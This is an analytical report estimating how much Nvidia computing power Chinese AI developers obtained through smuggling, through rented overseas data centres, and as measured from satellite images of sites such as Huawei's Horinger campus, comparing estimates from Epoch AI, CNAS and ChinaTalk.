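US prosecutors have indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, alleging that they steered $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. They also allege that the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, and that brokers diverted most of them to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion arrived. Prosecutors had not proved any of these allegations in court when Epoch AI published its model.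 If only the $510 million counted, the case would contribute about 29,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found servers containing about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted and assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. Some may instead have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but that doesn't show where the GPUs went.

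The best-established case involves 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global. A plea deal supports the claim that they reached China, but they account for less than 1% of the computing power on the list.

Epoch AI's totals for the two big cases also imply about 2.5 H100e per B200. Using 2.27, the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, would lower the list's total by about 20,000 H100e, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

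### What the detection rate does to the answer

To get from the list to a total, Epoch AI reduces it for chips that never reached China and for false or exaggerated reports. It then divides by the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have detected. A simplified version uses the middle of each range for the two big cases and assumes that all the chips in the smaller ones arrived:

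| Case | Alleged or missing H100e | Share assumed to reach China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000 H100e. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

| Detection rate | Calculation | Total smuggled, H100e |
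|---|---|---|
| 10% | 153,000 ÷ 0.10 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% (Epoch AI's median) | 153,000 ÷ 0.25 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 153,000 ÷ 0.60 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 153,000 ÷ 0.80 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate reproduces nearly all of that interval. The top of the range for the detection rate is unclear, because Epoch AI gives it as 80% in the main text and 60% in a footnote.

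The total also depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. At 25% detection, it is about 435,000 H100e if none did and 790,000 if all did.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its median partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses detection rates of 25% and 33%. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often trace the earlier deals. Very large schemes are also harder to hide, so the share of chips detected may be higher than the share of schemes detected.

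There are also reasons to think the rate is low. In June 2025, BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Shipping documents reveal little, since smugglers often mislabel their cargo. C4ADS searched trade data for restricted Nvidia GPUs diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or about 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities seized $12.2 million of AI servers in October 2026. The shipper had declared them as electrical components, so a search for the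 names of Nvidia products would have missed them.

### Counting sellers inside China

Selling these chips within China is legal, so some dealers advertise openly and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and was in contact with 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

Grunewald and Fist took these reports and assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors were active in 2024. They assumed that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Epoch AI uses the same ranges for 2024. It also assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, with buyers arranging the rest themselves. Using the middle of each range (on a scale of ratios, because the ranges are so wide), the calculation is:

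1. 75 vendors × 1,565 chips a year = about 117,000 chips.
2. 117,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 143,000 chips.

The number of vendors is uncertain by a factor of four and the sales per vendor by a factor of nearly 60, so better sales data would improve the estimate far more than another count of vendors. News reports suggest that a typical vendor sold about 200 chips a year, but some single orders were for 2,000 to 4,800 chips, so a few very large vendors could account for most of the market.

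For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200 vendors because less reporting was available. It also allows for larger dealers during the H20 ban from April to July. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in those months, including nearly $400 million through a single seller. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100e. Its estimate for 2025 averages 120,000 H100e per quarter, so most of the year's total comes from assumptions about unreported sales.

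Online listings offer another check. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese sites and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for individual GPUs. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per GPU listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives 98,400 GPUs. This is close to the other estimates for 2024 but supports them only weakly, because only some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, several sellers may have been advertising the same chips, and some listings were probably fake.

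### How Epoch AI combines the two sides

The resale side gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two sides, with more weight on diversion, and gets 660,000 H100e with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That interval is probably too narrow. The simulation averages two draws, so a high value in one often cancels out a low value in the other. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but both sets of evidence rely on reports from the same few newspapers, and they share five small cases.

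A simulation could instead pick one side at random in each run, to allow for the possibility that one method is wrong. If it picked diversion 60% of the time, the median would be about 590,000 H100e and the interval roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. There would also be about a one-in-six chance that the total was below 300,000, although Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true figure is higher.

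### Why three estimates agree

Epoch AI's results look fairly close to those from CNAS and ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total | 103,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

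The estimates for 2024 differ mostly because they assume different mixes of chips. CNAS assumed that about a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, which are much slower than H100s. Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were Hoppers. ChinaTalk took CNAS's median of about 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would choose the best chips available. With CNAS's mix, ChinaTalk's two-year total would be 415,000 H100e instead of 452,000.

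Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 168,000 H100e higher than ChinaTalk's. A little over half of the gap is because Epoch AI counts more chips, and the rest is because it assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. That assumption has good support. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after chip on the grey market, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments.

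The three estimates share many inputs, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges, and both later estimates rely on the Supermicro case. If the typical vendor sold half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three estimates would be too high.

The CNAS model has a second smuggling route, in which one to ten cloud companies in Asia each buy 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs and send 40% to 99% of them to China. Grunewald and Fist thought this was probably not a major route in 2024. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, it diverted about 37% of its GPUs this way, and a model based only on small vendors would miss most of them.

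### What mirror trade statistics show

Trade records offer a way to look for smuggling without counting cases or vendors. When goods move between countries, customs offices in both should record them. Comparing the two sets of records is called mirror analysis, and a large gap suggests that someone declared the goods differently at each end.

China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, more than six times the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded exporting to China. According to Juniewicz, in the Epoch AI analysis *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, smuggling would produce this kind of gap. Smugglers have reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, which has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, but much less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China.

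If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers with the chip mix and prices alleged in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 102,000 GPUs, or 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling.

Such gaps also have innocent explanations:

- **Origin and destination.** China records where goods were made, while exporters record where they are sending them. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Singapore, Malaysia may count it as an export to Singapore and China as an import from Malaysia.
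- **Broad categories.** The customs code for servers also covers ordinary ones, which companies can sell to China freely.
- **Timing and cost.** Goods can leave in one year and arrive in the next, and import values usually include freight and insurance. These differences are normally too small to explain a sixfold gap.
- **Errors and tax avoidance.** Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the gap between Chinese and American records of China's exports to the United States widened by $25 billion in a single year. It attributes such gaps partly to under-reported US imports.

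China records imports by origin, which can also hide smuggling. If smugglers move a Taiwanese-made server through Malaysia, China should record it as coming from Taiwan, so it would not appear in the Malaysian gap. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Adding this gap to the Malaysian one would be risky because both include ordinary servers.

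Nanos and colleagues divided the total value of the servers by their number to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, which is good evidence that many of them contained AI chips. But the average rose sharply only in 2026, so it is weaker evidence that smuggling explains the 2024–25 gap. Some of the valuable imports in 2026 may also have been licensed H200s.

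Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the country lacked proper records of who buys Nvidia AI chips and had asked the United States for the names of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

### Testing the 1.5-gigawatt claim

In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues repeated a claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They did not state the power they assumed per chip, so the number of chips depends on what the 1.5 gigawatts covers.

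An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts and a B200 at 1.0. With each GPU's share of the rest of an eight-GPU server, these figures rise to about 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts. Cooling and other equipment in the building might add another 30%. The table converts 1.5 gigawatts into H100e on each basis, counting a B200 as 2.27 H100e.

| What the power covers | If all chips are H100s | If all chips are B200s |
|---|---|---|
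| GPUs alone | 2.1 million | 3.4 million |
| Whole servers | 1.2 million | 1.9 million |
| Servers, cooling and other equipment | 0.9 million | 1.5 million |

If there are equal numbers of each chip and the power is measured for whole servers, the claim implies about 970,000 GPUs, or 1.6 million H100e. That is at the top of Epoch AI's interval, which covers only the period to the end of 2025. If Epoch AI's median is right, the claim would require smugglers to have brought in more than 900,000 H100e during 2026, nearly twice as much as in 2025.

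The available trade data support only part of such an increase. Nanos and colleagues identify at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-GPU server, that would buy 220,000 GPUs, or about 500,000 H100e if they were all B200s. The number is smaller if AI servers cost much more and cheap ordinary servers pull the average down. For example, at $1.4 million for a server with eight B300s, $11 billion would buy about 63,000 GPUs, or 160,000 H100e.

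Adding these amounts to Epoch AI's median gives between 820,000 and 1.2 million H100e. The 1.5-gigawatt claim is believable if it includes cooling or refers mostly to Hopper chips, but otherwise it looks high. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which could make up the difference. They share the details only with paying subscribers, so others can't check the claim.

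### Nvidia's changing position

Nvidia has said for years that it requires customers and partners to follow export rules, and that illicit trade would burden its business. In May 2025, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. That December, Nvidia said it was far-fetched that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, as a report had claimed.

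On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes the statement as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

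That explanation is partly right. Nvidia sells most of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and several distributors may handle a server before it reaches its user. But Grunewald and Fist point out that the law gives sellers little reason to look further, since criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. So Nvidia can follow the rules as it understands them without knowing where many of its GPUs are.

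Nvidia's earlier denials were never strong evidence that smuggling was rare, and Huang's admission doesn't help estimate its size. An independent inspection of Megaspeed's data centres would help. The existing count of 86,000 GPUs comes from Nvidia, and senators questioned Huang about his company's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

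### From the national total to one developer

None of these estimates shows which companies have the chips. Some went to buyers that don't develop leading AI models. For example, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

The clusters behind the five recent Chinese models that Unemployment Labs studied total roughly 15,000 to 23,000 H100e. Even Epoch AI's low estimate of 290,000 smuggled H100e is more than twelve times that total. Halving or doubling the national estimate therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a particular developer could have trained its model on smuggled chips.

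The size of individual deals matters more than the national total. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A developer would need about ten such orders for a cluster like the one estimated for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and the chips would have to be the same type and work together without Nvidia's support. A scheme as large as the one alleged at Supermicro could supply dozens of clusters that size. Developers that train on smuggled chips probably rely on a few large suppliers, so the arrest of one supplier could hurt them more than one would expect from the national total.

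Prices suggest supply tightened in late 2026. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States. After the November 2026 rule, a server with eight B300s cost about $3 million in China, more than twice the US price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). That is $375,000 per GPU, more than five times the $70,000 that Unemployment Labs assumed. At the higher price, half the money DeepSeek raised in 2026 would buy about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs instead of more than 50,000.

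## Chips rented in data centres outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could use Blackwell GPUs without smuggling them, by renting them in Malaysia, Thailand or Japan. It could send its code and training text over the internet and copy the finished model back to China. These chips should be counted in the developer's fleet for as long as it rents them, even though they never enter China. ChinaTalk, which calls its figure "the mother of all uncertainties", estimates that Chinese companies could access about a million H100e this way, more than they had from legal imports, smuggling or domestic production.

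Rented chips leave very little public evidence. Nvidia's accounts record a sale to a cloud company, and customs data show a server arriving in Malaysia, where it stays. Usually only a private contract names the Chinese customer. Unlike smuggling, renting was generally legal, so there are few indictments to draw on. Cloud companies may not count their Chinese customers' use, and King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knows of none that reports it to the US government.

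### Adding up known projects

One way to estimate the total is to list the overseas projects that journalists and researchers have found, estimate a size range for each, and allow for the ones nobody has found.

The largest item on ChinaTalk's list is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. Oracle's biggest cluster for ByteDance in Southeast Asia could eventually reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s, or 625,000 H100e. That would be about 60% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies, so the total depends heavily on how much of this cluster was running on the date in question. ByteDance also uses a smaller provider in the region, Aolani Cloud.

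ByteDance may not use all its overseas chips for language models. Some GPUs in Johor, for example, could be running video recommendations for users outside China. If so, counting the whole cluster would overstate the fleet behind ByteDance's Doubao models.

The size of Tencent's best-known deal is easier to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those equal about 34,000 H100e, more than three times the computing power of the 10,000 H200s that Tencent had received in mainland China by August 2026. The price is $80,000 per GPU, which works out to an implausibly high $9 or so an hour over one year but about $3 over three, so the contract probably lasts several years. Carnegie says that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity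 in contracts of five to seven years.

ChinaTalk adds ranges for other Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. Some of these ranges come from tender documents. A few sites, such as one used by the Chinese company INF Tech, have confirmed GPU counts, so their ranges are narrow. The simulation then multiplies the total to account for undiscovered projects. Its median is 1,026,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

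The multiplier greatly affects the estimate, but there is little evidence for it. If known projects came to 700,000 H100e (an invented figure), a multiplier of 1.1 would give 770,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. Aqib Zakaria, who built the simulation, had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) for capacity, but he did not know how many neoclouds had agreed or how much they had supplied.

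Reports of big contracts can also push the estimate too high, because they may give the planned size of a data centre that is still half empty. Smuggling adds a risk of counting the same chips twice, as both rented and smuggled. For example, an analyst might count all 136,000 GPUs imported by the cloud company Megaspeed as capacity that Chinese customers could rent, while Epoch AI counts some of the missing ones as smuggled.

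### From 670,000 to 9 million

King tried to set limits on the answer instead. The lower bound, about 670,000 H100e, is what Chinese companies are known to rent, according to press investigations. The upper bound is everything that they or anyone else could rent, which King reaches by elimination:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | about 20 million |
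| Leave out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | about 16 million |
| Leave out chips that US frontier developers use | about 11 million |
| Sort through the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" | about 9 million |

Chinese companies would reach the upper bound of 9 million chips only if they rented every available chip, leaving none for other customers. Reaching it would take 264 deals the size of Tencent's in Japan. King calls the bound outsized compared with what reporters have found.

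The figure of 9 million may be too high even as a measure of what is for rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that the big cloud companies rent out only part of their computing power. Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million H100e of the computing power it had acquired, and a developer whose software runs on Nvidia GPUs would have to adapt it to run on TPUs.

Actual use could have been below the lower bound of 670,000 if journalists reported contracts for chips that had not yet arrived, and ChinaTalk's interval starts lower, at 600,000. King still thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000, provided the reports are accurate. That assumes journalists have found nearly all the rented chips, which seems optimistic because there are many small providers and they disclose little.

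ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower bound, which is a reasonable allowance for missing projects. The two results support each other only weakly, since both rely on press reports about the same few large data centres. For spring 2026, a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million is a better guide than King's full range, because most of the range between 1.8 million and 9 million reflects what other customers might be renting.

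### Are chips in Malaysia too far away for training?

Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that it probably does.

The GPUs in a training run exchange data constantly, but they can all sit in the same building. The developer's staff in Beijing only need to send instructions, watch the results and copy files. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres away, so light in an optical fibre takes about 45 milliseconds to make the round trip, a delay an engineer would barely notice.

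Sending the training data abroad and the finished model back isn't much of an obstacle either, since both transfers are short compared with a two-month training run. At four bytes per token, V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens come to 132 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 29 hours. The finished model, with 1.6 trillion parameters at two bytes each, would take about 43 minutes.

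Delays between sites would matter if a developer split one training run between Malaysia and China. With ordinary training methods, the GPUs combine their corrections to the model after every batch of text, thousands of times in a run, and each exchange can involve about as much data as the model itself. At 43 minutes per exchange, the GPUs would spend nearly all their time waiting. A developer therefore can't simply combine 2,000 rented GPUs in Johor and 2,000 of its own in Inner Mongolia into one training cluster, but it can train a separate model at each site.

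Companies' actions also count against the claim. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. One stated aim of the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 licence rule is to hinder such training.

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article made the same objection and suggested that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were the bigger barrier. The reader gave no evidence, but the idea is plausible for some kinds of work. A company would have to send personal data abroad to train on its Chinese users' conversations or answer their questions there. Pre-training depends much less on such data, since a developer can collect most public web text from anywhere. The rules would also matter little for serving customers outside China.

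If the commenter is right, a developer would do best to pre-train abroad on rented Blackwells and serve its Chinese users at home on H20s and Ascends. Rented chips would then make up a larger share of its training capacity than of its whole fleet. An estimate that leaves them out could be badly wrong about the size of model the company can train, even if it is roughly right about how many Chinese users the company can serve.

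### Moonshot and the GB300s in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House science office director Michael Kratsios accused the company of breaking US export controls. He wrote on X that it had acquired servers with GB300s and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). He also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but presented no evidence for the second claim (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

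Kratsios published no evidence for his claims about the chips, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He did not say how many GPUs were involved, give any dates or name the data centre.

US law treats the two parts of the allegation differently. Selling GB300 servers to a company headquartered in China required a US licence even if the servers stayed in Thailand, but using someone else's GB300s there was generally legal in July 2026. Trump administration officials had also been examining whether suppliers were shipping advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which could make it harder to distinguish buying servers from using someone else's. In his statement, Kratsios did not make clear who owned the servers in Thailand.

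Unemployment Labs later matched K3's starting weights to a GB200 or GB300, which supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. The match makes it more likely that he had real information, but it doesn't confirm the location or the purchase. He gave no quantity, so the estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs for K3 still depends entirely on the training calculation.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called open models such as Kimi "excellent" and said the United States should embrace them instead of banning them, because shutting China out would push it to build its own technology. Some coverage presented him as disagreeing with Kratsios, but Huang did not dispute in those remarks that Moonshot used GB300s.

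Moonshot doesn't appear to have answered the Thailand claim since, but it has denied a separate story about servers inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on financing documents for a deal signed in August 2026. According to the documents, Moonshot was renting 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, from a Beijing company whose website calls it a drone distributor. That company had bought the servers from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot said the documents were inaccurate and that it had no relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

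The deal came too late to have supplied chips for K3. At eight GPUs per server, it covers only 256 B300s, or about 640 H100e, roughly a tenth of the cluster estimated for that model. The rent of $64.8 million comes to about $253,000 per GPU, three times what Tencent agreed to pay for each B200 in Japan. The two contracts may run for different periods, but Bloomberg also put the rent at about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. These price differences gave developers a strong financial reason to rent abroad while they could.

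### Nvidia's 51% requirement and the rush for capacity

In early November 2026, Nvidia itself began to limit overseas rentals. It told cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Five people told the newspaper that the requirement applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff had passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

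Nothing is in writing, and accounts differ on what the 51% measures. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a limit of half a customer's GPUs. The difference affects how many chips Chinese companies can use. If a neocloud has 1,000 identical GPUs and its Chinese customers pay 50% more per GPU than its other customers, a 49% cap on GPUs lets them rent 490, while a 49% cap on revenue lets them rent only about 390.

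Either version would have affected small providers most. A neocloud that built a data centre for a single Chinese tenant would have had to find other customers for half its business. A company like Oracle, with many large American customers, could have kept renting very large clusters to ByteDance without approaching 49%. Nvidia's requirement therefore only weakly limited the total that Chinese companies could rent, even if every partner obeyed it.

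On 12 November, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity because they feared that a spy scandal involving Huang would lead to new restrictions. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia chips overseas, and smaller developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The report relies on three unnamed people and describes inquiries and internal discussions but no signed contracts, so it does not justify raising the estimate of any company's fleet.

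They had only a week before the new licence rule took effect. Even a contract signed before then gave limited protection, because the grace period for existing large suppliers ends on 17 February 2027.

By 26 November, according to Stan, companies that sell Nvidia chips were telling neoclouds that they would supply none if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. This condition is far stricter than Nvidia's 51% requirement, and stricter than the US rule, which allows small amounts without a licence. Nvidia has also started asking neoclouds for lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates GPUs, according to reporting by The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. If Nvidia keeps those lists, it will know more about Chinese rentals than any outside estimator.

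Since the rule took effect, owners have put up for sale thousands of B300s, many of which had been meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. B300 rental prices have fallen by about 7% in a month. This suggests that Chinese customers are losing some planned capacity, but it is weak evidence of how much they were already using. Five thousand B300s, for example, would equal 12,500 H100e, about 1% of ChinaTalk's total.

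### What to change in an estimate

A rented fleet can shrink much faster than an owned one, because a developer loses a rented GPU on the day its provider ends the contract. An H800 that DeepSeek bought in 2023 keeps working regardless of later US rules. Estimates for dates after November 2026 should therefore list rented chips separately from owned ones.

Until 17 February 2027, the best assumption is that most existing rentals continue and that growth has stopped. The forecast should exclude planned expansions, including any part of ByteDance's 250,000-GPU cluster that isn't yet running, unless the provider gets a licence. ChinaTalk's estimate dates from spring 2026, so actual use in November may have been higher than its median.

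The table shows how much of ChinaTalk's estimate would remain after February, which depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many providers comply.

| Share of rented chips kept | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Half | 300,000 | 513,000 | 900,000 |
| One-tenth | 60,000 | 103,000 | 180,000 |

Chinese companies could keep much of this capacity under the rule only if BIS licenses the large clusters. Each data centre can supply them with about 758 H100e in total without a licence, so replacing a million H100e would take more than 1,300 unconnected sites. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are 45 times the limit. BIS says it will judge applications case by case, so it is unclear how many it will approve.

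Some providers may keep their Chinese tenants without a licence and risk losing access to future chip exports. A small neocloud with no plans to expand and five years left on a profitable contract might accept that risk, but Oracle could not, because it needs a constant supply of new Nvidia chips.

Developers that lose access to chips abroad will probably buy more Ascends and look harder for smuggled GPUs, though neither source could quickly replace a million H100e. Subtracting the lost rentals alone could therefore underestimate their fleets.

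The adjustment for a single developer depends on how it got its chips. ByteDance and Tencent have the largest known rentals, so they could lose the most capacity. DeepSeek's estimate should hardly change if Liang was right that the company built all its own clusters. Moonshot is the hardest to judge because nobody outside the company knows how much of its Blackwell capacity was rented. If K3's GPUs were in Thailand, Moonshot may have to train its next large model on different chips.

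## Measuring data centres from satellite images and power

Large data centres are visible in satellite images even when nobody discloses what is inside. Their chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually covers the roof or stands in rows outside, and analysts can use its size to estimate how many chips it serves. In an Epoch AI newsletter, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used this method to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia runs the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

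Smuggled, legal and Chinese-made chips all need cooling, so this method can detect capacity that sales records miss. However, it measures whole buildings, and a developer may use only part of one or parts of several.

### From cooling fans to chips

Analysts usually learn roughly where a data centre is from news reports or company announcements, then search satellite images of the area. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Chinese substations are often indoors, but their cables are still visible. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most of these features are recognisable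 when each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground, but the small fans on some cooling units are recognisable only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimetres.

The calculation then has two steps:

- IT power = number of cooling units × heat each can remove ÷ cooling overhead
- Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

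Epoch AI estimates how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google data centre in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit for the site implies 212 megawatts.

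For the second step, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.74 if Nvidia didn't make the server, so a 1-kilowatt chip takes up 1.74 kilowatts of the site's IT power.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because it has far fewer cooling towers than the others. In the other two zones they found four finished buildings with dense cooling. The estimate then runs as follows:

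1. The four buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT equipment.
2. About 76% of the server racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly occupied, which reduces the total to about 216 megawatts.
3. One building, with about 46 megawatts, was not yet operating. That leaves 170 megawatts.
4. At an average of about 1.5 kilowatts each, 170 megawatts can run 113,000 chips.
5. Cottier and Bye put these at 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100e.

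The images suggest that the other three buildings were running. One shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Cars were also parked outside one building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a data page on the site, used such signs to date the start of operations to June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August 2026 for the third.

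The images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. The resulting 105,000 chips are compatible with Huawei's production, since they are about 11% of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. This comparison doesn't independently check the chip type, because the same sales estimates determined the mix of chips.

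### The same megawatts, different computing power

Horinger has 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but only 7% as much computing power. The table shows each site's power per H100e, based on Epoch AI's estimates from August to November 2026.

| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
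| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 1.80 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

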